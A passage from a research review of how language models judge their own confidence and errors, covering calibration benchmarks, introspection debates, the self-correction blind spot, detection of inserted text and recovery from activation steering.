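In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) found no size trend at all in ranking. They tested five models from different families on three sets of questions. These are the P(True) results for MMLU, a collection of academic questions:

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
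| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 56% | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 60% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 48% | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4 billion (effective) | 38% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 billion | 35% | 0.67 |

The smallest model was much less accurate than the largest but ranked its own answers at least as well. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that self-assessment does not depend on scale. But each model judged only its own answers, so the small models may have done as well because their mistakes were easier to spot.

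In GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly large model, the stated judgment also did worse than an internal signal. Its P(True) was no better than chance on any of the three question sets, while the average log-probability of its answer tokens, which can be computed without asking the model to judge its answer, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74. The two methods used different decoding settings, so the answers were not quite the same. Ministral-3-3B had no consistent gap of this kind.

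Researchers usually have to ask commercial models to state their confidence in words or numbers, because outsiders cannot always see the models' probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random while always stating 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Pro, did worst, with 0.367.

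The larger model had the better Brier score in every family and generation compared. This need not contradict Kapikiran and colleagues, because the Brier score also depends on how often a model is right. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, but each gives the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time would score 0.24, while one that is right 95 percent of the time would score about 0.05, where lower is better.

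Even very capable models can be badly calibrated on hard enough tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and predict its chances of resolving them. On the 87 problems that were well posed and still open, it predicted an average success rate of 62 percent but solved only 9 (10 percent). It was better at ranking the problems by its chances of solving them, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model had kept only problems it gave at least a 50 percent chance, which limited how low its predictions could be.

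### Whether stated judgments follow the model's own probabilities

Comparing a model's stated confidence with the correctness of its answers does not show whether the model is reporting its internal state, because it could be estimating how hard the question looks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, therefore compared stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 with the probability the model had given its chosen answer. Across 30 open models and eight classification tasks, the two had an average correlation of only 0.135.

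The correlation tended to rise with size in pretrained models, but stayed flat or fell in the versions trained as assistants. The researchers attribute much of this to a lack of variation, since large assistants often gave their chosen answer a probability close to 1, and a number that hardly changes cannot correlate strongly with another. The flat trend may therefore result from post-training that pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, and does not show that larger assistants have less access to them. The scores that assistants reported were also less well calibrated than those of the pretrained versions.

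*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, although the entropy of their predictions distinguishes right from wrong answers considerably better than their stated confidence does. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the model has internal information about whether its answer is right that is missing from its reply.

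Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a stricter test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". One measure compared the probabilities of the two sentences, and the other came from asking the model which was better, with the options labelled 1 and 2:

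$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\ln P(S_1)-\ln P(S_2),\qquad \Delta_{\text{asked}}=\ln P(\text{"1"})-\ln P(\text{"2"})$$

The researchers averaged the second measure over both sentence orders, in case a model preferred one label, and repeated the test with several questions.

Both methods gave mostly correct answers, but their agreement was weak. Song and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a value of about 0.25. If two unrelated methods are each right 90 percent of the time, they will agree on 82 percent of pairs by chance. At that accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 would mean agreement on 86.5 percent of pairs, only slightly more than chance.

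Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters chose the grammatical sentence more accurately when their choice was measured by probability, while models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when they answered a question. Accuracy by probability was similar at all sizes, so part of what improves with size is the ability to handle the question. A study that only asks questions can therefore exaggerate the difference between small and large models.

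The researchers tested for privileged access by checking whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than those of very similar models, and found that they did not. In the OLMo-2 family, which includes models trained on the same data in a different order, a model's answers matched a very similar model's probabilities about as well as its own. A separate analysis found no such advantage in models with at least 70 billion parameters. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar result for confidence. A model's estimate of difficulty is about as informative about another model's performance as about its own.

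Song and colleagues also repeated the test on nonsense. They replaced the words of news sentences with random words of the same part of speech, or strung random words together, and asked models which of two words was the better continuation. Larger models' answers again matched string probabilities more closely, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models. The models only had to choose a word, so the result does not show whether they would have called the text nonsense.

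A model might use an internal signal without being able to describe it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted a method from animal research, letting models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. A model that can use its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Many commercial models did so to some extent, newer ones more than older ones. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between a model's decision to pass and whether it had previously got the question right never exceeded 0.3. The correlation with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached almost 0.5 in the best model. Models often relied at least as much on how difficult a question looked.

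### From wrong answers to nonsense

A model that ranks its factual answers well may still fail to notice nonsense, because an answer can be correct while the text around it is broken. The Phi-4 reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested often found the answer to an easy problem and then looped while stating it. A high P(True) would be appropriate for such an answer, even though the output as a whole should be recognised as nonsense.

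The tasks also draw on different information. Rejecting a false date takes knowledge of the world, while noticing cream in a dairy-free recipe mainly requires keeping track of what the text has already said, possibly over several pages. If a model's confidence partly follows the probability of its text, its confidence could even rise each time a loop repeats.

P(True) also removes much of the difficulty of noticing a problem. The researcher stops the model, selects a short answer, puts it in a clean prompt and asks a question with two possible replies. A model in the middle of a loop is not asked anything and must make its next prediction from a context full of repetition. If someone does interrupt to ask, the repetition is still in the context and may disrupt the reply.

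Existing evidence gives little reason to assume that a model with one skill will also have the other. Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model to predict which trivia questions it could answer. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a passage-completion task. Training on several tasks, including passage completion, raised the AUROC on that task to 0.85, so the signal was available but the model had not learned to use it from trivia training alone.

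Ackerman found a similar split between two kinds of self-assessment. In his other game, a model had to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it could no longer see, so it had to predict what it would say. The models that did well were not generally the ones that were good at deciding when to pass a question to a teammate. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, was one of only three whose success on both question sets he could not explain by a simpler strategy.

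## Whether it matters that the text is the model's own

A model might overlook a contradiction in its own answer and still notice the same contradiction in someone else's. To test for this, an experimenter keeps the text the same and changes only who appears to have written it. Researchers have done this mainly with wrong answers and ordinary prose, so the results are only indirect evidence about nonsense.

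### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, as a prefill that the model continues. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. The model stops after "The answer is 3." when that sentence is prefilled in its own answer, but explains that the answer is 2 when the sentence is in the user's message.

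The benchmark has 286 trivial tasks like this one, 1,313 school word problems into which GPT-4.1 introduced a reasoning mistake, and 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems in which a language model had made a real mistake. A model scores whenever it ends with the right answer. If $A_{\text{own}}$ is its accuracy when the error is in its own answer and $A_{\text{user}}$ its accuracy when the error is in the user's message, the "self-correction blind spot" is

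$$B=1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, solved 88.4 percent of the word problems when the error was in the user's message, but only 32.8 percent when it was in the model's own answer. Its blind spot is the proportional drop between the two, $1-0.328/0.884=0.63$, or 63 percent. A value of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means that the model does better with errors in its own answer. The average blind spot for 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5 percent.

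The two versions differ in more than the apparent author. A model continuing its own answer is at the end of a finished solution, where it is natural to stop. A model replying to a user begins a new response, and can easily read a message containing both a question and an answer as a request to check the answer. Tsui acknowledges that role and position change together, and makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship. In both versions, the errors were inserted rather than written by the tested models.

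Other designs separate these factors. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes two. In one, the text appears in an earlier assistant turn and the model rates it in a new turn. In the other, the prompt states who wrote the text. Models tend to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation implies it was theirs.

Most of the models in Tsui's benchmark could correct far more errors than they did. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. On the word problems, average accuracy rose from 18 to 80 percent, close to the 88 percent for errors in the user's message. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, though, and adding "Wait" gives the model a hint of this. A model that changed its answer whenever it read "Wait" would also do well, so a fuller test would add the word to correct answers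 too.

### Model size and the blind spot

The blind spot appears at every model size but is not equally large, though Tsui describes it as consistent across model families and scales. The table shows accuracy on the harder mathematics problems and the blind spot calculated from the two accuracies. For mixture-of-experts models, the number of parameters used for each token is in brackets.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Error in user's message | Error in own answer | Blind spot |
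|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 (37) | 77.5% | 47.5% | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 (17) | 71.0% | 45.5% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 (22) | 78.6% | 34.8% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 (17) | 58.0% | 26.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 61.2% | 15.4% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 35.9% | 24.6% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 75.4% | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 (3) | 77.9% | 19.4% | 0.75 |
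| Mistral Small | 24 | 49.6% | 1.6% | 0.97 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 70.5% | 25.4% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 18.1% | 2.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 57.6% | 14.1% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 | 65.8% | 5.8% | 0.91 |

The six models with at least 70 billion parameters have an average blind spot of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the eight smaller ones. Almost all of the difference comes from how the models handle errors in their own answers. The larger models averaged 64 percent and the smaller ones 61 percent when the error was in the user's message, but 32 and 11 percent when it was in their own answer.

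Comparisons within model families give mixed support for this apparent effect of size. The blind spot is much smaller in Llama 70B than in Llama 8B, though the two come from different releases and may differ in post-training. In Qwen2.5 it is the same at 7 and 72 billion parameters on this set. On the word problems, the 72-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 58 percent of the time when the error was in its own answer, so its blind spot cannot exceed 0.42, compared with 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 shows no steady trend with size.

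The larger Llama model had a larger blind spot on two sets of logic puzzles. In one set, the model has to work out where objects end up after a series of swaps. When the error was in the user's message, accuracy rose from 25 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model to 93 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the error was in the model's own answer, accuracy rose only from 7 to 13 percent. The blind spot grew from 0.70 to 0.86, even though the larger model was more accurate in both cases. A comparison by size should report both accuracies, because the blind-spot ratio alone would make the larger model look worse.

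### The role of training

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely show an assistant correcting its own mistake. Tsui checked this by counting words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on" in training datasets. The median example contained none in five datasets for ordinary assistants, compared with 170 in OpenThoughts3, which consists of text written by a reasoning model.

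Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. More than 98 percent of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking and not new mathematical knowledge. With the error in its own answer, it then performed about as well as the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B:

| Errors | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3 70B |
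|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks | 13.6% | 61.9% | 53.8% |
| Word problems | 1.9% | 36.3% | 27.5% |
| Harder problems | 2.0% | 23.2% | 24.6% |

A modest amount of training made up for a nearly ninefold difference in size. Reasoning models, which often restart mid-answer, have small or negative blind spots. Differences in training could therefore explain part of the gap between small and large models.

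The model's hidden states also differ depending on whether an error is in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Tsui took the hidden state at the last token of each error in both positions and averaged the differences to get a direction for conversational role. Steering the activations away from the "own answer" end of this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

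### Errors the model made itself

The figure was much lower for errors that models had made on their own. Tsui collected wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had written and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, depending on the model and the type of question. Some of these corrections may have been lucky second attempts. The other corrected errors were ones the model could have caught when it first wrote them but did not.

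Most of the remaining errors may have been beyond the models' ability, since a model that cannot solve a problem usually cannot find the mistake in its solution. This limit may matter less for nonsense, because a model doesn't need mathematics to notice that a sentence has appeared forty times. All three models were small, so the figures don't show how this share changes with model size.

A model also detects its own errors less reliably than errors it did not write. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions and then check each answer. It accepted 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means that the model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it scored 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when the researchers substituted plausible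 wrong answers, and 5.08 when the substitutes were unrelated to the question.

The model wrote each wrong answer because it gave that answer the highest probability, which makes its own errors the hardest for it to reject. The result therefore need not mean that the model favours its own work. The substitutes support this explanation, because the model's score depended heavily on how plausible they were even though it had written none of them. The same pattern could appear with nonsense, because a model is most likely to write a contradiction that it rates as plausible.

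Moving a loop between the two positions would create another problem, because a new turn interrupts the pattern. A model continuing a loop in its own answer is at the point where more repetition is most likely. After the interruption, it might comment on the loop simply because it has started a new reply, regardless of who seems to have written the text.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

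Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot depends on whether small disturbances in the hidden states grow or fade. They describe how a small change in one hidden state $h_{t-1}$ affects the next with a matrix of partial derivatives, $J_t$, and multiply the matrices over $T$ steps:

$$F_T=J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1$$

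The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. Applying $F_T$ repeatedly makes any disturbance fade if $\rho$ is below 1, and makes some disturbances grow if it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho\geq 1$, because an error that does not fade also distorts the predictions the model would need to notice it. They report $\rho$ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary assistants with blind spots above 60 percent, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10 percent.

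They also derive a threshold for words such as "Wait". If $\kappa$ measures how strongly the word changes the hidden state, it should trigger correction when

$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

For $\rho=0.95$ the threshold is 0.026, and the estimated $\kappa$ for "Wait" is 0.243. But by the paper's own theorem, a model with $\rho=0.95$ has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. For models that do have one, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should remove it. The proof also shows that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold, but then concludes that it must be above it.

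Petrova and Vejsiu's central argument treats an error in the user's message as fixed tokens and an error in the model's own answer as a disturbance in the hidden states. But in Tsui's benchmark both errors are inserted tokens, and the model processes them in the same way. Petrova and Vejsiu also argue that self-correction requires reinforcement learning and that supervised fine-tuning cannot produce it. Their proof covers only training on error-free examples, whereas Tsui removed most of the blind spot by fine-tuning on examples with corrections. The training-data explanation is therefore better supported than the spectral theory, which also makes no prediction about parameter count.

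### Can a model report its own temperature?

A model that correctly describes something about itself may have inferred it from its own text, as any reader could. Researchers have debated this using the sampling temperature, a setting that affects which words end up in the model's text but that the model never receives as input.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.0, a now outdated model, to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether the model's own temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low", because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

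Comșa and Shanahan call the model's report of its temperature a minimal case of introspection. They define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Here the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its answer. They do not count as introspective a report in which Gemini Pro 1.5 described how it had written a poem and said that it had read the poem aloud several times, because the model was probably imitating how human writers describe their work. Both cases illustrate a conceptual argument, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often the temperature reports are right.

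Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that the definition is too broad. Three of them also ran the grammar study that found no privileged access. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. This meets the definition, because the fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer, so Song and colleagues reserve "introspection" for cases of privileged access.

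Their first experiment varied temperature and style independently. Four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The researchers used 21 temperatures from 0 to 2 and ran each combination three times. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting.

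The second experiment compared three kinds of judgment, using only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. A model judged the temperature straight after writing a sentence, when shown one of its own sentences in a new prompt, or when shown a sentence by another model. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the models did no better straight after writing than when judging another model's sentences.

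These results don't support privileged access, but they are only weak evidence against it. If no reader can tell the temperature from such short sentences, we would expect equal scores. The requests for factual and crazy sentences also made style a misleading clue, by design. A more informative test would use something that outside readers can judge well above chance, as they easily can with crude nonsense, and check whether the writer does better still.

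The thermometer example succeeds as an objection to the definition, but a reading that anyone could take can still be useful. Someone who learns of a fever from a thermometer can take medicine. Similarly, a model that rereads its soup recipe and finds a repeated step can move on to the next one, even though any reader would have noticed the repetition. A model therefore doesn't need privileged access to recover from nonsense. Privileged access matters when someone wants to rely on the model's own report instead of having an outsider check the text, which is the use Song and colleagues have in mind.

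Comșa and Shanahan raise the related difficulty that any language model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier text. They try to limit this by having the model write the sentence and judge it within a single answer. That helps only partly, because with open models an experimenter can also switch models partway through an answer, as Pipis and colleagues did with looping solutions.

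The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence from other tasks. It cites Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. According to Comșa and Shanahan, the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

### Detecting inserted text

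Researchers can also give a model text it did not write, present it as the model's own, and ask whether the model wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted an argument, often for the opposite choice, into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of the assistant's text came from someone else.

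They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts the model detects and the share of its own texts it correctly accepts:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{detection rate}+(1-\text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

A model that always claims the text, or always disowns it, has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 had among the best results. It never disowned its own text, and it detected 9 to 35 percent of the texts that argued against its usual choice, depending on where they appeared. With no false positives, a detection rate of 35 percent gives a balanced accuracy of $(0.35+1)/2$, or about 68 percent, and a rate of 9 percent gives about 55 percent. A more detailed prompt or room to reason raised detection considerably, while a warning before the model began to write raised both detection and false positives.

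Across models and conditions, balanced accuracy in detecting inserted text was barely correlated (0.08) with how often a model abandoned the inserted position. When the inserted text was the start of the answer, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed it in 28 percent of cases, and departed from it without flagging it in 12 percent. When the text was in an earlier turn, the figures were 4 and 28 percent respectively.

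In many of these departures, the model may have been returning to its usual opinion. For every model, the odds of departing were at least six times as high when the inserted text argued against the model's usual choice as when it argued for that choice. A model might similarly leave a loop because its normal way of answering takes over.

Models also relied on clues that have little to do with authorship. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed how often it disowned the text. In transcripts of coding tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every coding transcript, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 was good at judging whether it had written coding transcripts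 but near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse.

Wang and colleagues removed many of these differences by giving 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. The conversations came from public collections, so a model could do well by noticing a turn that did not fit the rest, without recognising any writing as its own.

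A more local test is to change part of a text and see whether its writer can find the change. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues' *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* did this with six commercial-grade models and 36,000 stories, using either the same model or another one to make the change. The writers did better than chance. Their success varied widely with the pair of models, fell as the stories got longer, and was lowest for changes near the beginning or end. But only the writers were asked to find the changes. A careful reader who had not written the story might have found them too, from a shift in style, so the results do not establish that models have any special knowledge of their own text.

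### Naming the author

Models often do poorly when researchers ask them more directly who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. Their accuracy was close to the 10 percent expected by chance, and most rarely named themselves. G. and Lindsey found lower entropy on a model's own text, at least in large models, but this difference may not affect the model's answer when it is asked who wrote the text.

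*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* reports that this small model could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, while the pretrained version could not. The study attributes the difference to the model's experience with its own outputs during post-training. However, a model's text is easier to tell from human text than from another model's, because assistants share many habits. A review of earlier work in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) also notes that results vary with test format, conversation structure and subject.

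When asked whether they wrote a text, some models may judge its quality instead. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it. This would be especially misleading with nonsense, because a model shown its own scrambled recipe might recognise that the recipe is nonsense and deny having written it for that reason. An experimenter should therefore ask separately whether the text makes sense and who wrote it.

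### What an experiment has to hold fixed

To claim that a model recognises its own nonsense as its own, a researcher has to separate the model's skill as a reader from the difficulty of the text. The simplest way is to have two models read both their own nonsense and each other's. Let $D_{rw}$ be how accurately reader $r$ tells writer $w$'s nonsense from $w$'s sound text. For models $A$ and $B$, the average advantage on their own text is

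$$S=\frac{(D_{AA}+D_{BB})-(D_{AB}+D_{BA})}{2}$$

Suppose a large model $A$ scores 80 percent on its own nonsense and 95 percent on a small model's, while the small model $B$ scores 65 percent on its own and 50 percent on the large model's. The advantage is $S=(80+65-95-50)/2=0$, because the large model's nonsense is 15 points harder for both models. This difference in difficulty makes the large model seem worse at judging itself and the small one seem better. If the large model scored 86 percent on its own nonsense and the other figures stayed the same, the advantage would be 3 points.

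All four comparisons need the same question, amount of computation and position in the conversation. For example, the text could always be in an earlier assistant turn, with the judgment in a new one. The researcher also has to remove hidden tags and match the length, subject and quality of the sound texts. Otherwise a model could rely on the clues that Wang and colleagues found.

Even a positive $S$ might only reflect familiarity with a style. A stricter test would compare the model with an outsider equally familiar with that style, such as a model from the same family with nearly the same training. Only an advantage over that outsider would suggest privileged access.

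The test has to vary the apparent author separately from the real one. Each model should read both its own nonsense and the other model's, with each text labelled in one condition as the model's own and in another as someone else's. If its judgments change only with the label, it has a role bias like the one in Tsui's benchmark. If it does better on text it really wrote, whatever the label, that would be evidence of self-recognition.

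## Whether models stop and recover when disturbed in mid-answer

A researcher can test whether a model stops by itself, without asking it about its text, by pushing it off course while it writes and continuing to push. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, did this with five open models and counted how often each one broke off, started again and did better. The largest model did this much more often than the other four, but the models differed in too many other ways to conclude that size was the reason.

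### Pushing a model off topic

The researchers used 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or add two fractions. When undisturbed, the models scored about 91 out of 100 on average.

To disturb the answers, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as cooking terms. Each feature $k$ has a direction $d_k$, and the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the hidden state at one layer, for every token the model wrote:

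$$h'=h+b\,d_k$$

They picked concrete features unrelated to the question. A weak push has little effect and a strong one produces repetition or gibberish, so they adjusted the strength $b$ for each feature until the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 on average.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, acting as judge, split each answer into attempts and scored each one separately. It marked a new attempt only where the model explicitly said it was starting over. A restart counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

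In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability and amplified a feature for body positions while it answered. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The feature was still amplified during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law of refraction.

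### How often the models restarted

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its 4,877 answers. It restarted successfully in 3.8 percent, about half of those cases. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, each restarted in at most 1.2 percent of answers and restarted successfully in under 1 percent.

Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers, so the disturbance caused the restarts seen in steered answers. Llama-3.3-70B was also well ahead with four other judge models. The result does not depend on the autoencoder. When the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from its hidden states for random Wikipedia articles, 3.6 percent of answers contained a successful restart.

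Llama-3.3-70B restarted much more often when the prompt included a reminder to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting. Its restart rate rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and successful restarts rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent of answers. About half of its restarts succeeded with or without the reminder. The reminder had less effect on the smaller models.

The model could therefore have restarted in many of the answers where it carried on. But McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder may also make phrases such as "let me start again" more likely regardless of what the model has written. Giving the reminder without any steering would show whether the model also restarts good answers.

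### Reading the text is enough

A model that restarts might be responding to the disturbance in its hidden states or only to the text it has written. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers by the steered Llama-3.3-70B and prefilled them into the same model without steering.

The unsteered model restarted in 7 percent of cases after 500 characters and in 11 to 13.5 percent after longer extracts. About 95 percent of these restarts were successful. With the steering left on, the same questions produced restarts in only 2 to 3 percent of answers, and about half of those succeeded. (This is lower than the 7.4 percent in the main experiment because the extracts had to come from answers that stayed off topic for some time.)

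The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to cause a restart, so the restarts are not evidence of privileged access. The steering seems to interfere with both noticing the problem and fixing it. McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the extracts only into Llama-3.3-70B. If they had also prefilled them into the four smaller models, they could have compared all five on identical text.

What happens after a restart is harder to explain, because the model has to stay on topic while the steering continues. The researchers took 447 answers with restarts and compared how well the steered model did from three starting points:

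| Starting point | Average score of what follows |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
| On-topic passage from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

A passage of on-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than a general passage does, or from internal processes that the correction triggers.

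Selection may also explain part of the difference. By the paper's definition, the restart had worked in all 447 answers, so the text after the correction was likely to score well. The other two conditions used new continuations that nobody had selected for success. The comparison would be fairer if the model continued several times from each correction.

### Removing features and training the habit

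The researchers also looked for features that help to cause restarts. They paired the 38 questions with the right answers and then with shuffled ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero in the steered Llama-3.3-70B lowered the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, without making first attempts worse. When they instead removed random features with similar activity, the rate was 7.9 percent.

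This is a causal test, which the studies of loop probes mostly lacked, and it shows that something in the hidden states contributes to restarts. It is less clear what these features represent. They were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of answers with a restart as in answers without one, and their activity began to change before the restart appeared in the text. But about half of them were no more active for shuffled answers than for matching ones, and their labels include document formatting and hesitation in speech.

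A check on 20 new questions gave a similar result with much less data. Successful restarts fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent of answers when the researchers removed all 26 features, and to 3.3 and 2.9 percent when they removed each of two subsets alone. It would be odd for removing all the features to have the smallest effect, but each percentage represents only 7 to 12 answers, so the differences could easily be chance.

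Finally, the researchers tried to teach the behaviour to Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples of a model wandering off topic, admitting it and then answering the question. The researchers trained Llama only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to wander. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering. But the share of successful restarts did not rise, even though the examples contained answers to the same 38 questions.

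Tsui's fine-tuning of the same 8-billion-parameter model improved its corrections, but nothing was disturbing its hidden states at the time. McKenzie and colleagues note that continued steering may limit the quality of any second attempt. Training can raise the restart rate without changing a model's size, so a low rate in a small model may only mean that it has not learned the habit of announcing corrections.

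### Why this is not yet a size effect

Llama-3.3-70B differs from the other four models in family, release or post-training as well as in size. Within Gemma 2, successful restarts stayed at or below 1 percent as model size increased from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The only comparison within the Llama family is between two releases, 3.1 and 3.3.

The researchers also disturbed the models at different depths:

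| Model | Layers | Steered layer | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 33 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 22 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 16 | 10 |

Llama-3.3-70B had by far the most layers left to counteract the disturbance. McKenzie and colleagues had an autoencoder for layer 50, but steered the model at layer 33 because the recoveries were clearer there. They acknowledge that this choice could bias the result. For Gemma-2-27B, they tried two layers and kept the one with more restarts.

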